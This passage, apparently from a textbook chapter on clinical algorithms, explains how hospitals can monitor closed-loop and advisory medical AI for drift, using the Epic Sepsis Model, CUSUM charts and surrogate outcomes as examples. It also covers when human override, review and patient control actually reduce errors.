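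## Monitoring a loop after release

*Drift* is a change over time in patients, data or practice that makes an algorithm less accurate than when it was tested. It can affect an algorithm that passed every test before release, even if nobody changes the code. Nobody checks each action of a closed loop, so a hospital that uses one has to monitor the loop's data to detect drift.

### How drift arises

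Some drift affects the algorithm's input data. For example, newer tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, detect much smaller amounts than older tests did. If a model treats any detectable troponin as a warning sign, it will flag more patients after the laboratory switches to a newer test, even though their hearts are no worse. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) includes this example in a checklist for hospitals.

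The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also drift. Statins lower the risk of heart attack, so a model built before doctors prescribed them widely will overestimate the risk for many of today's patients. The inputs may all look normal, but patients of the same age and blood pressure now have fewer heart attacks.

A change in clinical practice can have either effect. Many hospitals use *order sets*, bundles of tests and treatments that a doctor can order together. Suppose doctors used to measure lactate only when they suspected sepsis, and a model learned to treat the order itself as a sign of risk. If a new order set then includes the test for every emergency admission, the order no longer shows that a doctor suspected sepsis.

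Slow drift can be hard to notice at the bedside. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care records from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. In 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in the earlier period. A nurse caring for a few of those patients would be unlikely to notice the difference.

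### What staff can check at once

Staff can check several things on the day the software acts, before they know the patient's outcome. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 30% of patients have no lactate result, up from 5% | The software now covers a ward that rarely orders the test |
| Input ranges | The average lactate is 18, up from 2 | None, because the laboratory has switched units |
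| Action rate | The software flags 20% of patients, up from 9% | Patients are sicker |
| Overrides | Doctors reject 15% of recommendations, up from 5% | New staff are unfamiliar with the system |

These checks are quick, but they don't measure accuracy. They would miss the effect of statins if patients' recorded risk factors stayed the same. Conversely, a large change in an input may make no difference to the predictions.

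Removing the approval step also makes overrides less useful for monitoring. Doctors using an advisory system accept or reject every recommendation, which gives the hospital a continuous record of disagreement. In a closed loop, the hospital learns of disagreement only when somebody happens to intervene.

### The cost of waiting for outcomes

The hospital usually has to wait to find out whether decisions were right. Suppose a system makes 50 decisions a day and its error rate rises from 2% to 4%. If outcomes arrive after 90 days, the system makes 4,500 decisions before the first useful signal, including about 90 extra errors. A one-day delay would reduce this to 50 decisions and one extra error.

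Even then, the first outcomes rarely show whether the error rate has changed. At an error rate of 2%, the hospital expects one error a day, but on about a quarter of days it will see two or more by chance. Somebody has to decide how many bad days indicate a change. Feng and colleagues recommend *control charts*, a tool from industrial quality control that plots a measurement over time with limits for its normal variation. Staff investigate when the measurement crosses a limit.

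### A cumulative-sum chart

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they are too large to put down to chance. For the system with 50 decisions a day, the normal number of errors is one a day and the hospital wants to detect a rise to two. It picks a value between them, 1.5, as the daily allowance. Each day it takes yesterday's total, adds today's errors and subtracts the allowance. If the result is negative, the total returns to zero:

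*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 1.5),

where *x*ₜ is the number of errors on day *t*. The chart raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold, here 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

No single day before the ninth looks alarming, but the errors since day 5 add up. Without the reset to zero, a long good spell would offset later errors and hide a deterioration.

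With a threshold of 5, this chart detects a doubling of the error rate after about ten days on average. When the error rate has not changed, it gives a false alarm about every 300 days. Lowering the threshold to 3 cuts the average detection time to about six days, which avoids roughly four extra errors, but raises the frequency of false alarms to about one every eight weeks. The better threshold depends on how much harm an error does and how much work an investigation takes.

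When outcomes take 90 days, the choice of threshold hardly matters. The hospital would detect the change after about 100 days with the higher threshold and 96 with the lower one, so getting outcomes sooner would help far more than refining the chart.

Detection also takes longer when a hospital makes fewer decisions. A small hospital that makes five decisions a day needs ten days to collect as much data as the larger one collects in one, so the same chart would take more than three months to detect the doubling even if outcomes arrived immediately. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could pool their monitoring through regional networks that already exchange health records.

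Using many charts can produce too many false alarms. The current version of the Epic Sepsis Model uses 66 inputs. If a hospital gave each input its own chart, and each chart raised one false alarm every 300 days, staff would get a false alarm about every five days. Feng and colleagues describe methods that combine inputs into fewer charts, though a combined chart makes it harder to tell which input has changed.

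### Early signals that stand in for outcomes

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. Time in range is a surrogate for the complications of diabetes. For a sepsis alert, a hospital might track how quickly patients get antibiotics, which it knows within hours, instead of deaths, which may take weeks to count.

A surrogate measure fails when it improves but patients' outcomes do not. Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, of whom 125 have sepsis, and it raises the share who get antibiotics within an hour from 70% to 90%. If the extra 200 patients are typical of those flagged, 25 have sepsis and 175 do not. If the 25 would have recovered just as well with antibiotics an hour later, the hospital would report a 20-percentage-point improvement even though nobody had benefited and 175 people had risked side effects needlessly.

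The surrogate was a reasonable choice before the alert existed, because doctors who gave antibiotics quickly had usually recognised sepsis. The alert broke that connection by prompting antibiotics for people without sepsis. A hospital can guard against this by tracking a likely harm, such as antibiotics given to uninfected patients, and comparing the surrogate with deaths once those figures are available.

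Accuracy is a poor surrogate too. The systematic review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* concludes that an accurate sepsis model doesn't automatically help patients. Some evidence suggests that alerts can help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Admissions to intensive care did not clearly change. These results concern sepsis alerts in general, so they can't show that a particular product saves lives.

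### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model is advisory, so a failure can cause missed cases and wasted attention rather than a wrong dose. Even so, it is the best-documented example of how long a widely used algorithm can run before outsiders measure its accuracy.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. They used the records of 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alert when the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

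The AUC of 0.63 and the two-thirds of cases missed come from this study. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already treated most of the 843 promptly, but 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The alert might therefore have prevented a delay for about one in 38 flagged patients.

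Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients and that staff might have missed them.

The threshold argument is weak. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but raise the share of missed cases above two-thirds, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The tuning argument is stronger, because local adjustment could have changed the ranking of patients. The 183 patients might have benefited, but each would have come with 37 other alerts.

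Part of the disagreement came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. A billing code is also a surrogate, so a model can predict accurately which patients will get the code and still be much worse at predicting who will become ill, and when.

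Timing was another weakness. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reports a later analysis in which the model was only about 53% accurate when researchers used only data from before a blood culture was ordered. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

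#### What the pandemic did to the alerts

Hospitals had to respond to sudden drift when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported too many of them.

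A CUSUM on the share of patients with alerts could have detected this without outcome data. The weekly share stayed at 9% or 10% before the first case, then rose to 11%, 15% and 21% in successive weeks. With an allowance of 10.5 and an alarm threshold of 4, the CUSUM stays at zero until the first case, reaches 0.5 a week later and 5 the week after that. The alarm would have come about a week before Michigan's nurses got the alerts stopped. This test favours the CUSUM, because the allowance and threshold were chosen with hindsight and the figures are averages across 24 hospitals.

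The alarm would not have shown that the model was wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. According to the study of 24 hospitals, which did not measure accuracy, a higher share of alerts was to be expected because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Either way, staff had more alerts to answer when they had the least time for them, which was a good enough reason to intervene.

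#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own records. According to the company, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original in the same patients.

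The improvement is substantial, but results varied widely between sites. One health system needed a threshold of 14 to detect 60% of sepsis cases, and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or get many more alerts. At the thresholds that detected 60%, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour until a blood count is available, which excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis at one site.

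A sepsis model's measured performance depends heavily on how researchers count its predictions. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the untuned version of the sepsis model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, over 31,951 hospital stays. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

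Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the eight hours before onset, so it ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, which left less time for false alarms. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert overload, reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, more useful alerts. The model was untuned and may do worse than a tuned one, but a hospital that plans to silence alerts should test the model with silencing on.

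The alerts may also have inflated the model's measured accuracy in the four health systems. The definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so some flagged patients may have met the definition partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the model reduces deaths.

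### How many hospitals check their own software

Local checks matter because many hospitals now use such models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% of American hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses, and 41% used it to recommend treatments.

The American government's health IT office, ONC, has published survey results on how hospitals check predictive models. Among hospitals that used such models in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some for accuracy, and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after installation. Only 58% had done this post-installation checking for all or most of their models, and 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital did any. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report evaluating accuracy locally.

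These figures probably overstate how much useful monitoring hospitals do. Hospitals reported their own practice, and about half of those invited did not reply. A hospital that checked a model once, a month after installation, could give the same answer as one that runs a control chart every day.

Regulators' databases can't fill the gap, because somebody has to suspect the software before reporting it, and when an alert fails to fire, the patient's decline looks like ordinary sepsis. The pump faults described earlier were easier to notice because a user can see that a pump has stopped. The reports alone also can't show what share of algorithm errors the databases catch, because unreported errors never enter them. Finding that share would require an independent count to compare with the reports, such as a review of a random sample of patients' records.

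### Deciding in advance when to stop

A hospital needs a stopping rule that sets out who watches the loop and what result makes them suspend it. In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Several groups can bring different expertise, but each may assume that another is watching. One named person on each shift should have the authority to suspend the loop, and a committee can decide later whether to restart it. If suspension had to wait for a monthly meeting, the average delay would be about 15 days, longer than the CUSUM took to detect the problem.

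When to suspend a loop should depend on the care patients would get without it. Suppose the loop's error rate has risen from 2% to 4%, but staff who make the same decisions by hand get 5% wrong. At 50 decisions a day, suspending the loop would increase errors from 2 to 2.5 a day. In this case, a CUSUM alarm should start an investigation, and the hospital should suspend the loop if the error rate exceeds 5% or if the investigation finds a cause that could quickly get worse. Some faults, such as reading lactate in the wrong units, justify suspending the loop before the chart raises an alarm, because the next recommendation could be badly wrong.

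The hospital has to set the threshold before release because almost every bad result has a possible innocent explanation. A rise in alerts may mean that patients are sicker, and a fall in apparent accuracy may mean that the loop's own interventions are working and distorting the measurement. Staff who have spent a year installing the software will be inclined to accept such explanations, and the errors will continue while they discuss them. If they choose the threshold after seeing the data, they can always set it just above the latest figure.

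Davis and colleagues warn that licences for commercial models may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain them. Switching the model off may then be the only remedy until the supplier releases a new version, so the hospital should make sure before signing that it can do this without the supplier's agreement. It also needs a safe fallback. If nurses have stopped making routine sepsis checks because they rely on the alert, the plan has to name who will resume the checks when the alert is switched off.

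## When human override protects patients

A person can *override* a single automated action by stopping, changing or refusing it, whereas suspending the loop stops it for every patient. Relying on overrides means assuming that the person notices the error, knows better than the software what to do, has time to do it, and does not reverse good decisions. Each assumption holds in some settings but not others, and if they fail often enough, human review adds more errors than it removes.

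### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an algorithm errs in a share *e* of its decisions and a person reviews all of them. The reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose an algorithm gets 2% of decisions wrong (*e*), and a human reviewer corrects 50% of those errors (*c*) but wrongly overrides 3% of the correct decisions (*f*). In 1,000 decisions, the algorithm makes 20 errors. The reviewer corrects 10 of them but introduces about 29 new ones, raising the error rate from 2% to 3.94%. Review reduces errors only if *e* · *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) · *f*, so this reviewer would have to keep *f* below about 1%.

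With a worse algorithm, one that erred in 20% of cases, the same reviewer would reduce the error rate to 12.4%. This reviewer lowers the error rate only when the algorithm errs in more than 5.7% of cases. A hospital that replaces a poor algorithm with a good one may therefore find that its old review process now does harm.

To catch an error, the reviewer has to notice it, know what to do instead and act in time. A reviewer who succeeds at each step 80% of the time catches only 51% of errors (0.8³).

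Errors also differ in severity. Suppose 2 of the 20 errors would each do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Without review, the total harm is 2 × 100 + 18 = 218 units. If the reviewer's 10 catches include both severe errors, the harm falls to about 39 units, even though the number of errors nearly doubles. A reviewer who reliably catches the worst errors can therefore be worth having despite a poor overall score. But if two of the 29 wrong reversals were equally severe, the total would be about 237 units, and review would again do more harm than good.

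### Noticing the error

Automation bias often leads people to check a machine's output too little to notice its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

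| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 29% |

The last column follows from the other two. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have been wrong on 30% of the images, so only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The result probably exaggerates the problem in real clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how readers responded to supposed AI advice rather than to a real product. Every image came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong unaided.

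Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

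Doctors recognised most of the unsafe drug doses in a simulation study. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, and then saw a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, as in a closed loop. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses. The figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion and would probably have stopped the dose after getting one.

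The kind of error may explain part of the difference. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, showed that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe. By contrast, in a mammography study that AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes, radiologists looked less at the area of a cancer when the AI missed it, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Challen and colleagues also report that automation bias seems strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. An insulin controller that withholds a dose because of a falsely low reading is similarly dangerous, because the user sees nothing unusual.

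Reliable software makes the problem worse. Challen and colleagues describe *automation complacency*, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. If a loop makes 50 decisions per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, a nurse encounters an error about once every 20 shifts. So *c* may fall as *e* falls, and a reviewer who caught half of a mediocre algorithm's errors may catch a much smaller share of a good one's.

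People also respond less to alerts after a long run of unhelpful ones, a tendency called *alert fatigue*. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A high override rate can be reasonable. If only 10 of 100 alerts matter, a doctor who overrides the other 90 has made no mistakes, but a doctor who overrides 90 at random has the same override rate and will, on average, dismiss 9 of the 10 that matter. Hospitals therefore need to examine a sample of overridden alerts to interpret the rate.

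### Knowing better

A reviewer who notices something odd still needs a better answer, and one popular remedy is to have the software provide explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure. Clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not restore it, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023). On these figures, the losses would cancel the gains if the model were misleading for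 about 28% of patients. In the sepsis simulation, doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the dose was unsafe, and did not go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong.

Training doctors to evaluate AI output does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three unaltered cases were unaffected,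 the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with partly wrong advice did worse than doctors with none.

Experiments with planted errors may also overstate how much doctors rely on such tools in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* used a live trial to compare notes that doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's report on the patient. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the trial did not test what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study that did find harm in ordinary care. Clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of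 the false diagnoses led to unnecessary drugs.

Clinicians sometimes make better decisions than the model advising them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports an experiment with six complex decisions, in which 228 American critical care physicians received advice from a model that did well on average but badly in complex cases. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56% of the time, whereas following every recommendation would have given 32%. Because the advice was wrong about two-thirds of the time, physicians had many errors to correct and few chances to reject good advice.

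Human involvement can also worsen results when the software is strong. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unassisted group. The physicians either did not get the best answers out of the model or did not accept them.

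Written cases favour software because everything relevant is already in the text. At the bedside, a doctor may know something that is missing from the software's data, such as that a sensor has come loose. This kind of knowledge is the best reason for an override. A reviewer who only reinterprets the same data is much less likely to improve on a good algorithm. The screen should therefore show which facts the software used, so that the reviewer can see what is missing.

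### Having time to act

The doctors in the sepsis simulation had as long as they wanted to judge each proposal. If the noradrenaline controller gives thirty seconds' notice of each change and the anaesthetist looks at the screen every two minutes, the anaesthetist will see only a quarter of the proposals in time. An anaesthetist who recognised 83% of the unsafe ones would then stop only 21% of them. A sound with every proposal would help at first, but a controller that acts once a minute would produce 60 sounds an hour, and the anaesthetist would soon learn to ignore them.

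Research on TREWS, the sepsis alert linked earlier to faster antibiotics, suggests that patients do better when clinicians respond promptly. According to Physician's Weekly, Roy Adams of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had identified before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%. That works out to a mortality of roughly 14% with a quick response and 18% with a slow one. Patients with a quick response also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

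In this observational comparison, the researchers adjusted for many factors but could not randomise how quickly doctors responded, so the quick response may not have caused the whole difference. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that doctors may have responded late because their team was small or overwhelmed, which could harm patients with or without an alert. All the patients had triggered an alert, so the comparison is evidence about responding to alerts rather than about having them.

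The analysis covered only patients who had sepsis. It left out patients whom a doctor rightly refused to treat after a false alert, so it can't measure the main benefit of having a doctor confirm the alert. It therefore doesn't show that the software should order the treatment itself to save the three hours.

### Leaving correct decisions alone

People sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. In the sepsis simulation, doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. With *c* at 83% and *f* at 29%, review reduces errors only if more than 26% of the software's doses are unsafe, and no hospital would install software with that error rate.

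That calculation is too harsh on the doctors. Nobody knows the ideal dose for these patients, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely for the same patient. A doctor who stops a safe dose and gives another safe dose has not harmed anyone. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, so the labels were reasonable. The 29% therefore includes much harmless disagreement. Stopping safe doses that often would still be a serious problem for a loop, which has to treat patients consistently and would lose automatic control every few decisions.

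Having a person review fewer decisions can reduce errors more than improving how well they review. Suppose the software flags the 100 decisions in 1,000 about which it is least certain, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. The reviewer from the opening example, with *c* at 50% and *f* at 3%, catches 7.5 errors and makes about 2.5 correct decisions wrong. That leaves about 15 errors, compared with 20 without review and 39 when the same person reviews everything.

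*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives some support to this approach. In this randomised trial, 72 doctors trained in AI considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was deliberately wrong in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cue may have worked because it made doctors think harder or because it flagged the wrong answers. The distinction hardly matters for patient safety, provided the rating models don't make the same mistakes as the model they are checking.

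A hospital can measure *c* and *f* for its own staff. It can plant errors among the decisions awaiting review, with a block that keeps them from reaching patients. It can also ask specialists to re-examine a sample of the decisions that reviewers changed. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 35% and 65%. Seeing planted errors also makes reviewers less surprised by real ones.

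### Losing the skill to take over

Review and fallback both work only if staff can still do the work themselves. In an observational study discussed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined endoscopists whose hospitals had introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI, according to Scientific American. The doctors may have lost skill or concentration, but the patients examined without AI may also have differed from those examined earlier.

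A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For experienced endoscopists, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

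The Norwegian evidence is somewhat stronger, because it is prospective and used the same endoscopists throughout. For the experienced group, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), while the fall in the earlier study corresponds to about 0.73. But the two studies counted different things, and three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but researchers have not yet shown that it is general.

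The risk of losing skills could be greater with a closed loop. An endoscopist with AI still handles the instrument and inspects the bowel, while an anaesthetist with an automatic infusion may not adjust noradrenaline by hand for months. Regular manual practice guards against this and adds little expected harm. In the earlier example, expected harm was 40 per 1,000 patients with manual control and 35 with the loop. If staff controlled one operation in 20 by hand, the average would rise from 35 to 35.25 per 1,000.

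### Four forms of oversight

| Form of oversight | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Infrequent decisions that can safely wait and are hard to undo | Decisions every few minutes, or harm from delay |
| Veto within a time window | Harm that develops over minutes or hours, with somebody watching | An absent or busy supervisor |
| Review of a sample | Many small decisions whose harm is slow and reversible | One error that can do serious harm before anyone reviews it |
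| One person supervising many loops | Loops that seldom need help and can wait safely until it comes | Several alarms at once |

Requiring human approval suits decisions such as starting a long-term drug, where an hour's wait does no harm. It is impractical for insulin, because a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At ten seconds each, the user would spend 48 minutes a day approving them, including at night. Approval also adds to the feedback delay. In the delay model, one extra step before a correction takes effect cuts the largest stable *k* from 2 to 1, so a controller that waits for approval may have to make smaller corrections.

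The time a supervisor has to veto a proposed action must be long enough for them to realistically understand the proposal and respond, but short enough that the delay doesn't harm the patient. Some decisions are too urgent to meet both conditions.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions can reveal a repeated fault, though it can't protect every patient. The program described earlier made 1,000 decisions a day, including 5 errors from one faulty rule. A pharmacist who reviews 50 random decisions a day has a 22% chance each day of seeing at least one of those errors. If the pharmacist recognises every error, finding the fault takes about four and a half days on average, by which time the program has made some 22 errors. If the pharmacist recognises only half of them, it takes eight and a half days. This delay may be acceptable for prescription renewals if patients can be contacted before they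 take many of the wrong tablets, but not for intravenous drugs.

Having one nurse supervise many loops saves the most labour, but there is a sharp limit to how many one nurse can handle. Suppose each loop raises an alarm twice an hour at random times, and each alarm takes two minutes to handle. A nurse with 10 loops is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, and a patient waits about 2 minutes on average before the nurse can start. With 14 loops, the nurse is busy for 56 minutes and the average wait is 14 minutes. If a network failure set off all 14 alarms together, the last patient would wait 26 minutes. A 26-minute wait might be tolerable for slowly rising glucose, but even the 2-minute average wait with 10 loops could be too long for falling blood pressure.

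When harm develops in seconds, none of these forms of human override works. Dose limits and a safe fallback mode then have to protect the patient, with people checking afterwards whether these safeguards worked.

### When the patient overrides

In automated insulin delivery, the user is usually the only supervisor. Unlike a remote clinician, users are always with the device, can feel some episodes of low blood sugar coming on, and know about plans that affect their glucose, such as an afternoon run. They also bear the consequences of errors, so they have good reason to pay attention.

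Users can still override the pump wrongly. Suppose the user from the earlier examples, whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, has a reading of 250 and 2 units still active. The pump adds 0.8 units, enough to reach the target of 110. Half an hour later, the reading has barely fallen, and the impatient user adds another unit by hand. When all the insulin has worked, glucose will be 60, which is too low. A pump that displayed the active insulin and the predicted glucose would give the user a good reason to wait.

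The patient may also be unable to override the system when an override is most needed, because severe low blood sugar can cause confusion or unconsciousness. A sleeping user has to hear an alarm first, and users who have had many false alarms may not respond quickly. A young child depends on a parent. The system must therefore prevent dangerous lows without relying on the user, even if the user can handle most other problems.

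Too much supervision is itself a burden. Challen and colleagues use the term *unscalable oversight* for monitoring that takes too much time to be practical, and give the example of an insulin pump whose user must report what they have eaten in exhaustive detail. People who can't keep this up will enter rough guesses or nothing, and the software will calculate doses from inaccurate or incomplete records.

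Some patient overrides only look like errors. A user may keep glucose a little high before a long drive or an exam because a low would be worse than usual. This is poor control by the controller's target, but the user has chosen a different balance of risks. Patients may refuse treatment from a doctor, and they should be able to refuse it from a pump, even if overrides make their glucose worse on average. An adviser can point out that risk without taking away their control.

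### Who carries the blame

After a loop harms a patient, investigators will ask why the supervising clinician did not stop it. There is a good reason to hold clinicians responsible for what they supervise, since making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help decrease automation bias, as Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. A doctor who expects to have to explain a decision is more likely to examine it.

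This reason does not apply if the clinician could not have prevented the harm. Accountability does not enable a nurse to answer two alarms at once or to see that a sensor is reading falsely low. Blame may also push clinicians to protect themselves at patients' expense. Suppose a hospital punishes missed errors but never wrong reversals, and the reviewer in the opening example responds by overriding more often. If *c* rises from 50% to 70% and *f* from 3% to 6%, the final error rate increases from 3.9% to 6.5%.

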